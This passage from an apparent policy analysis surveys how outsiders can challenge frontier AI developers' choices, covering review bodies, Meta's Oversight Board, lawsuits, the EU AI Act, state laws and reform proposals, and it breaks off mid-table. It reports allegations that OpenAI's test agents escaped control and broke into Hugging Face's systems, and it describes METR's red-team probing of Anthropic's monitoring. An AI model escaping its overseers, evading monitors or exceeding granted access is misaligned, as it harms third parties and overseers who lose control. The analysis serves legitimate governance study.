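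The hardest problem is a developer that complies before the reviewer has ordered anything. It might informally ask the reviewer's staff what they would accept and then do that, which would leave no order to appeal and no stated reason to dispute. Something similar happened in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers later visited to ask what the distributors had done about the listed titles. The commission had no power to ban books, but a distributor stopped selling the ones on the lists. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship.

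A law could require the reviewer to publish any informal advice and let the developer challenge it in court. This would help a developer that wanted to resist, but it is not sufficient, because few companies sue a body that will judge their next product. Complying before being asked is not always a problem. If a developer tests the final version because it expects the reviewer to ask for the results, the review has worked without the reviewer having to ask. It is a problem when the developer gives up a lawful option because of what it believes the reviewer would like, and cannot point to any published reason.

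The argument holds despite these cases, but only in a narrower form. A body whose only power is to set aside choices does not direct the decision-maker if its reasons leave at least two workable options, it cannot keep adding objections, and it gives no private instructions.

### Judges who ran schools and prisons

The argument also assumes that the reviewer will stop after setting a choice aside. In the United States, some judges began by finding a violation and ended up managing institutions. Abram Chayes, a law professor at Harvard, described this change in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). In a traditional lawsuit, two parties disagree about a past event, the judge decides who is right, the loser usually pays, and the court's involvement ends. In the newer suits over schools, prisons and mental hospitals, many groups took part and much of the evidence concerned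 the future. The parties negotiated a detailed order, which the judge had to enforce and revise for years.

Chayes largely approved. He thought judges were insulated from political pressure, could hear from the people affected and could fit a solution to each institution. His colleague Lon Fuller was more doubtful about what courts can do well. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Fuller compared some problems to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Training a model is a problem of this kind. An order to remove biological data might make the model safer but less useful to doctors, and the developer would have to repeat its other tests.

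The school district of Kansas City, Missouri, shows how far supervision can go. In 1984 a federal judge found that the state and the district had not removed the effects of racial segregation. He could not order the mostly white suburbs to take part in the remedy, so he approved a plan to make the city's schools good enough to attract suburban students. The plan eventually paid for a planetarium, a 25-acre farm and higher salaries for nearly all the district's employees, and its annual cost approached $200 million. In 1987 the judge nearly doubled the local property tax to help pay for it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1990) that he could not impose the tax himself but could order the district to raise it despite limits in state law.

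The Court reviewed the plan again in *Missouri v. Jenkins* (1995) and ruled five to four that the judge had gone too far. He could not order salary increases to attract suburban students, because the violation he was correcting was within the city's district. He also could not keep the programme going just because test scores were below the national average, since low scores might have many causes besides segregation. The majority reminded him that the aim was to return the schools to local control.

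The district proposed much of the programme that the judge ordered and was glad to have it, while the state paid most of the bill. But attractive schools and better test scores were goals without a clear end, so the judge always had a reason to order more. The order in *Brown v. Plata*, by contrast, set a numerical target, so everyone could tell when California had complied.

Judges sometimes take over part of an institution because it has not obeyed their orders. In 2006 a court-appointed receiver took control of medical care in California's prisons after the state had failed to carry out earlier orders to improve it. A reviewer of AI developers could face the same pressure. If a company ignored an order to retest a model, the reviewer could give up or take on more of the company's work. Large fines would be a better answer, because they make disobedience expensive but let the company decide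 how to comply.

Congress tried to limit court management of prisons in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. Under the act, an order about prison conditions may go no further than necessary to correct the violation and must use the least intrusive means. After two years, prison officials can ask the judge to end the order, and the judge must do so unless a violation continues and the order is still needed to correct it. Idaho's care-budget settlement suggests why an end date is useful but also risky, since the state could have waited for that date without building the system it had promised.

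### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy algorithms as well as pay for past conduct. In one of the first cases, it alleged that Everalbum had misled users of its photo-storage app about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms it had built from the data.

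These orders are more like setting aside a decision than direction, though they look drastic. The FTC did not tell Everalbum what to build next, and the company could train another model on photos it had permission to use. Deletion also removed the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine might not have done.

A deletion order would be a much heavier remedy against a frontier developer. Training a leading model is so expensive that the threat of deletion alone could make the company accept conditions the regulator had no power to impose, and nearly all the FTC's deletion orders are settlements. Deletion would also be a poor fit for the model in the example, because the developer could run the missing test without retraining the model. Deletion makes more sense when the fault is in the training, such as the use of unlawfully collected data.

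The FTC's compliance programmes are closer to supervision. Its 2019 order against Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty, lasts for 20 years. The company has to review every new or modified product for privacy risks before introducing it, and an outside assessor checks the programme. But Facebook still decides what to launch. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it left the company's business model and incentives intact.

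Long supervision can therefore leave the most important choices untouched, the opposite of what happened in Kansas City. It can also become stricter. In 2023 the FTC proposed to bar the company from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar the company from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme fully complied. The second proposal would have turned a duty to review products into a requirement to get permission before launching them.

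### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, created the Oversight Board as an outside reviewer, though no law required it. People who have used up Meta's appeals process can ask the Board to review a decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta protects the Board's independence by funding it through an irrevocable trust, and cannot take back committed money over a ruling it dislikes. The present funding lasts until 2027.

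The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. On policy, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days (Oversight Board, 2024). In September 2026, the Board said Meta's deepfake rules were fundamentally inadequate, ordered Facebook to remove deepfake videos of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026). Meta had to remove the videos but could reject all nine recommendations.

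Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). The Board's five-year report states that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of recommendations. That figure is probably too high, because the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave 74 per cent for the broader category of "implementation or progress".

In more recent data, the results depend heavily on what counts as success. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated on 7 August 2026, lists 24 recommendations that the company had answered since January.

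| Meta's response | Recommendations | Completed by 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing fully | 4 | 1 |
| Implementing in part | 11 | 2 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 | 0 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 | – |
| No further action | 2 | – |

Meta had accepted 15 of the 24 (63 per cent) at least in part, or 79 per cent counting work it said it already did. It had fully carried out only one (4 per cent), but many of the others were only a few months old, so that figure should grow.

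Meta can also mark a recommendation "complete" after doing less than the Board asked. The Board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, Meta's old tool for tracking posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It asked Meta to prove this with a list of the former users and their waiting times. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta described a new application portal, declined to share a list for privacy reasons and marked the recommendation complete.

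Some of the Board's advice has had large effects. Meta now tells users which rule a removed post allegedly broke. The Board also objected when Meta removed posts using an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei, who was then the country's supreme leader. Meta later allowed the slogan, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent across the accounts that the Board's report compared. A single case can change a policy when the company agrees with the Board's reasoning.

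The Board has had less influence when Meta has already chosen a different course. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful conduct and cut back automated enforcement. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people and to reduce the risks. More than a year later, Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

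A similar dispute concerns Community Notes, which let users add context to misleading posts. Meta asked the Board for advice on expanding the programme beyond the United States, and later announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the notes might replace professional fact-checking there. In September the Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with testing carefully before expanding, but was still waiting for Meta's criteria for judging the risks in each country.

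Even advice that Meta accepts can leave the original problem unsolved. After the 2022 election in Brazil, the Board asked for a framework to evaluate Meta's work on elections, including public measures of its performance. Meta said in June 2025 that it had created the framework. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that the public measures still did not exist, after Meta had wrongly removed an American protest group's account and restricted the Brazilian president's advertising accounts.

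Meta's Oversight Board can substitute its own decision about a post, but on policy it can do little more than demand reasons. It has no intermediate power, such as setting aside a new rule and leaving Meta to write another. Using that power would not amount to directing Meta, as long as the Board's reasons left the company several ways to rewrite the rule. But Meta would have had to agree to it, and obeying a ruling on one video is far less of a burden for a company than changing a policy that affects billions of people.

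Meta's consent also determines what the Board can hear. The Board began to review account bans only in 2026, and it soon raised "due process concerns" about them, as Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that a company not control a reviewer's jurisdiction and that the reviewer have a guaranteed right to see the evidence. A frontier developer that copied the Board would meet neither condition. Because a model release resembles a policy more than a post, the developer's board could also only recommend that the company test the untested model.

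## How frontier developers' choices can be challenged today

People who object to a frontier developer's choices rarely have a reviewer to appeal to. They have to use laws that mostly deal with other matters, such as copyright or consumer protection, or use publicity to pressure the company. Some of these attempts have worked.

### What happened in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues studied how people contest AI by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit" and "petition", and adding cases from the news and earlier research. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of those responsible, and stopped collecting when new cases added no new categories. One researcher coded all 43 cases from press reports, official statements and court documents, and two others each checked half.

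The challengers targeted a system's outputs, its design, the setting in which an organisation used it, the organisation's own practices, or infrastructure such as data centres. Those responsible usually resisted, and their resistance took six forms.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise's first report of an accident omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian |
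| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Justify the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called Britain's exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | Confidentiality agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about a planned data centre |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse workers while it appealed against a fine |

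Pi and colleagues sort the outcomes into four levels. At the lowest, the organisation makes a symbolic gesture or does nothing. At the other levels, individuals may get compensation or have a decision reversed, or the organisation may repair or abandon the system, or a structural outcome may change a law or a wider policy. The cases all attracted publicity, so they cannot show how often challenges succeed, but comparing them suggests why some do.

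In one case, authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books, including pirated copies from a collection of about seven million. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that its use of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled within months, agreeing to destroy the pirated files and pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. The authors had a strong position because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, or up to $75 billion for 500,000 works.

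Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, changed its service before any court had decided a case against it. Sewell Setzer III, 14, killed himself in February 2024 after a last conversation with one of its chatbots. His mother sued, other families followed, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18, which it could do without giving up its main business.

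The third case is a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew thousands of signatures and worldwide publicity, but no leading laboratory paused. Pi and colleagues classify the outcome as symbolic or none.

They conclude that challenges tend to stall when the harm has not yet happened and the demand threatens an institution's core interests. The pattern comes from only a few cases, and anticipated harm alone does not explain it. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019 because campaigners feared future abuse, and Apple cancelled a plan to scan users' photos before it had scanned any. The San Francisco campaigners could ask elected officials to pass a binding law, and Apple could drop one feature and keep selling phones. The signatories of the pause letter had no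 comparable forum, and they were asking companies to stop the work their investors were funding.

### Lawsuits over training data and injuries

Anyone who has suffered a loss can sue a developer if some law makes the developer liable for it. The developer then has to answer in court and usually has to hand over relevant documents, so a lawsuit gives private people more power to demand answers than any other route. But American federal courts hear only cases brought by people with an actual or imminent injury, so someone who thinks next year's model will be dangerous normally can't bring one.

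Authors can use copyright to challenge where a developer gets its training data. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated files, but not to destroy models or stop training on books. A developer that buys its books can rely on the fair-use ruling in that case, although the ruling does not bind other courts. Copyright also does not help someone who objects to lawfully obtained data because the data might teach a model to design a pathogen.

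Suits over injuries mostly concern deployment. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. By October 2026 it faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These cases can make a company add safeguards for people like those already hurt, but they are less likely to change a decision to release a model whose main risks are new.

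### Objections to training on personal data

In Europe, people can object to developers training on their personal data before it has harmed them. Developers usually justify this training by their "legitimate interests", and Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing justified that way. The developer must then stop using the person's data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and it normally has a month to reply. People can also complain to a data-protection authority, which can order the developer to stop.

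Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving people more information and a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on European users' public posts after the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta went ahead about a year later, also with an objection form, and a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training.

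The complaints led Meta to delay training and let individuals opt out, but it still trained its models on the posts of everyone who did not object. One person's objection makes almost no difference to what a model can do. Objecting also works best before training starts, since developers cannot reliably remove one person's data from a finished model.

A ruling also has little effect on a company outside the authority's reach. Pi and colleagues report that four EU countries fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, and that the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law does not cover it. The leading developers have offices and customers in the EU, so that argument would be harder for them to make.

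### State attorneys general

American state attorneys general can act for the public without showing that they have suffered a loss themselves. They also supervise charities, and this gave them unusual power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled its business.

OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Campaigners, including Not For Private Gain, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said that the California Attorney General's Office had investigated for a year and a half and secured concessions, including a commitment from OpenAI to prioritise safety.

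One concession required the nonprofit to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, points out that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now not also on the company's board. The campaigners helped change who controls OpenAI, but they cannot enforce the agreement themselves. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued over the company's direction, and his claims had failed by June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

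Attorneys general have also used consumer-protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users. The states have reason to expect results, because Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

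California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 goes further, because it concerns what OpenAI does before it releases a model. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. The office says this was unfair competition and a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community.

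*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that every major laboratory faces the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The investigation has already produced information that outsiders could not have obtained. The attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he also says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A watchdog without subpoena powers, which can only request information, can expect to get less than the state did.

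### Complaints and expert alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most capable, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Outsiders can raise a concern under three of the Act's articles.

| Article | Who can use it | What they need | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | The national market surveillance authority takes the complaint into account |
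| 89 | Companies that build AI systems on the model | A reasoned complaint that identifies the facts and the rule | The Act sets no deadline for a decision |
| 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the stricter category | The European Commission may investigate |

Article 85 of the EU AI Act, which looks the most generous of the complaint provisions, sends people to a national authority. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though the authority can ask it to act. A bank that built its loan system on a faulty model could complain under Article 89, but an applicant the bank refused could not. Members of the public can send evidence to the scientific panel's experts but cannot require the panel to alert the Commission.

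The Commission's powers are much greater. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave it these enforcement powers in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by.

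The Commission's power to withdraw a model over a risk that has not yet caused harm would address the main weakness of lawsuits. But a person who complains cannot make the Commission use that power, and the Act does not require it to give them reasons if it decides not to.

### Three state laws and the allegations against OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments the framework requires. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish its reasons within 30 days. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. Members of the public can report a serious incident to the state's emergency office, but the law does not entitle them to a decision.

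New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to California's, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could find broken promises that outsiders would not see.

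Private parties cannot enforce SB 53's safety duties, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties. New York likewise leaves enforcement to the state. Private parties probably cannot sue under Illinois's law either, since courts there rarely infer a right to sue that a statute does not expressly create. California's unfair-competition law allows private suits over unlawful business practices, but only by people who have lost money or property as a result. A watchdog group would struggle to show that a missing risk assessment caused it such a loss.

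Two allegations against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a watchdog, illustrate how this works. The first, made in February 2026, was that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that its framework called for in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. According to Fortune, it also conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Whether the allegation is correct therefore depends on how to read a document that OpenAI wrote.

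The September allegation is stronger. In May, OpenAI published a new framework under which it would assign every new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini reports that the safety documents for its next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to assessments under an older framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments do not clearly make up for the missing tiers. OpenAI could still argue that it had assigned the tiers internally, or that the older assessments met its legal duty.

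No court has ruled on either allegation. The title page of California's November lawsuit lists unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large under the law.

SB 53 also gives outsiders no way to dispute the standard itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that developers choose their own rules and only have to follow those. A company could weaken a promise it found inconvenient and publish a justification, even if the justification convinced no one.

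Pressing such claims can expose watchdogs to legal demands. During its dispute with Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project and on Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Johnston said the company had demanded all his group's communications with journalists, among others. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI executive said the aim was to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Even if that was the only aim, a small organisation has to spend time and money responding.

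### Review by invitation

Some outsiders see more of a developer's work because the company gives them access. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

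METR had seen examples that the public version left out, and they made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report could not have made that criticism. In an earlier exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

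Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, and METR cannot make it change anything. Still, the review gives customers and regulators a reason to ask for better evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. That would let evaluators find problems earlier, but a company could still release a model over their objections.

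### Employees who object

Employees know about choices that outsiders cannot see, and developers depend on their work. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He was back within five days. The dispute was about who should run the company, but it showed how much power staff have when nearly all agree.

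Employees seldom agree about safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", while a colleague who thought the danger was serious stayed. A resignation draws attention to a concern but removes someone who could have raised it inside the company. Companies can also protect themselves from employee pressure in advance. Google employees who opposed Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, had little effect, and Pi and colleagues note that the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services.

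SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, which is the law's one clear private right. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response, but the employee has no right to have the decision changed. In the EU, the general whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

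### Consultations and user protest

Developers sometimes ask the public how their models should behave. Microsoft's draft code of conduct says the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own scope without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries and changed some passages where their views differed from the Spec.

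Developers train models to follow these documents, which are among the few places where an outsider can comment on a model's goals before a company finishes training it. But unlike an American agency that has invited comments on a rule, Microsoft and OpenAI don't have to answer serious objections. The companies also choose the questions, and neither has asked the public whether to train the next model.

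Users can have more influence when they threaten to leave. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a model they found warmer or had built their work around. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Users had no legal right to the model, but OpenAI could restore it cheaply and would have lost subscriptions if it had refused.

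OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that very few people still chose it. The protest that had brought the model back had little to do with safety. The Raine family's lawsuit concerned GPT-4o, and critics thought its warmth made it harmful to vulnerable people. A company that responds to whichever users complain most may therefore restore a product that others have good reason to want withdrawn.

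### Choices that outsiders cannot challenge

A released model leaves evidence that anyone can examine, but use inside the company leaves much less. Charnock and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state regular summaries, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a description of how the developer has used a model. Neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public. Outsiders may not know how long a model works unsupervised, or how many of its changes to the training software a person checks.

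The Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July. Outsiders could not have challenged the testing during those two months because they did not know about it.

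The table shows the best route for each type of choice and what that route misses.

| Choice | Best route today | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Where training data comes from | Copyright suits and data-protection objections | Lawful data that makes a model dangerous |
| Goals and training methods | Comments, if the developer invites them | Any duty to answer |
| Whether to train a more capable model | None | The whole decision |
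| Testing and use inside the company | A suit by a state or by someone the company has harmed | Risks that have not yet harmed anyone |
| Whether a model is ready for release | A report to a state attorney general or, in the EU, an expert alert | A right to make the authority act |
| Safeguards after release | Suits by injured users or by states | New risks, except where the EU intervenes |
| Withdrawing a model | User protest | Any right to keep it, or to have it withdrawn |

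The decision to train a more capable model comes before all the others, and outsiders have no way to contest it. The EU comes closest to offering one, by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for the stricter rules. But this does not give anyone else a right to object. Developers would not have to reply if the signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause made the same request today.

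## Proposals for making frontier developers' choices contestable

In 2026, researchers, legislators and the head of one frontier developer published plans that would let someone outside a company stop it from training or releasing a model. That power alone does not make the company's choices contestable. If an official can block a release but never has to hear from the watchdog groups that want it blocked, those groups are hardly better off than before. A complete plan has to specify who may challenge a choice and on what grounds, what evidence they can see, how soon they get an answer, what the reviewer may order, and who oversees the reviewer.

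### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An answer counts only if it names a person, gives a date and a number that someone else can measure, and identifies a stopping power that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested such a power may say so instead.

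The first proposal is to name an owner for every important decision. Before acting, the company records who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It later adds the outcome to the record. The public sees a summary that names the owner but not the employees who objected. If the decision goes badly, a public review checks whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. The review does not condemn a reasonable decision for a bad result, because judging people only by results can make them avoid hard cases, as when surgeons judged only on their death rates refuse the sickest patients.

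The second measure is a supervisory team inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee and money from a pooled fund. The team could halt training runs above a published computing threshold, releases above a stated level of capability, and agents working outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). It would take a concern to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The design comes from banking, where supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Banking also shows that supervisors may wait too long to act. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power.

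The third measure is two published clocks for each new model. One records how long the company took to build it, and the other how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. The independent body would define what counts as a completed review. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", which grows when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the open questions about the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building. To limit this debt, each company would publish a rule for what it must finish before the next big step. If the rule allows no serious open questions and the company starts training its next model when a review has left three, outsiders can see that it has broken its own rule.

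For now, the proposal asks a company only to publish its decision owners and clocks, which it could do on its own. The supervisor's power to order a stop would need a contract, and eventually a law, because a company could withdraw from the contract when a stop mattered most. Stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind the rest.

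The rules left for later are the ones a challenger would need most. They cover what evidence justifies a stop and how long it lasts, and they include a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast right of appeal, and a published reason whenever someone overrides a stop. Somebody would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act, because a supervisor who never stopped anything would otherwise leave no decision to appeal.

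The plan gives insiders good access to evidence but the public no way to start the process. A watchdog could criticise a company's published answers, but could not refer a concern to the independent body. The plan also relies mostly on analogy for support. It lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank capital rules, which its authors describe as illustrations rather than proof that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies had to keep such records. The first step would at least require few resources to try. If one laboratory published its records, outsiders could see whether they contained anything worth disputing.

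### Public rules and the deployer's last word

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a process open to more people. Institutions that the public already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators, would adopt the rules that guide important AI systems, publish their reasons and schedule revisions. People could petition for a change, and the institution would have to respond. For example, a person who thought a model's rules on medical advice were too loose could object before anyone was hurt. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts petitions from anyone and must respond within 180 days, although the response can be that it needs more time.

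Rules of this kind could cover a model's goals, which outsiders can now only comment on. They would not by themselves settle whether a company should train a larger model. The paper also measures success partly by whether people regard power as rightful, which is risky. It cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that legal form alone made people in China see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. A procedure can therefore win acceptance for a decision-maker without making it answer to anyone. The paper warns against this, calling it "legitimacy-washing". A better sign of contestability would be how often petitions change a rule.

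Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes that the deployer, the organisation using a model, should have the final say, but only over particular actions. Suppose an AI agent at a bank is about to send customers' files to an outside law firm. The bank should decide whether to allow this, because the model's developer cannot know whether the bank has approved that firm, and the bank would be responsible for any leak. Wang accepts that the developer or another "upstream" authority should decide whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools, because developers see the evidence of danger first.

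The paper is partly a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued in a June essay that frontier models should have to pass technical tests as aeroplanes do. Wang does not reject such tests. A deployer with the final say could refuse to use a badly tested model but could not stop its release or make the developer answer for it.

Wang's main principle is that authority should go to whoever bears the consequences, which has wider implications than Wang draws. The bank bears the legal consequences of a leak, but its customers lose their privacy. Many people whom a dangerous release might harm are neither developers nor deployers, and under this principle they have a claim to some authority. Wang also acknowledges a possible bias from being close to the implementation of the action-recording system that the paper favours.

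### Plans for government review

A government can bind companies that would refuse to sign a contract. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

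The government could block a company's internal training and use of a model as well as its release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's condition that these decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process". A proposed speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would give challengers time to act without anyone having to order a hold. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

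Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds the plan too weak. The group's median estimate is that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Lifland supports the power to block a model because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products, but expects disputes over its use because nobody can yet measure the risks well. A computing limit would be easier to enforce, since an inspector can count chips and hours more easily than judge whether safeguards are adequate.

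Three proposals in Congress contain similar powers, and none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares these bills with the other two plans that include a power to stop.

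| Proposal | How someone outside could block a choice | What else outsiders could decide |
|---|---|---|
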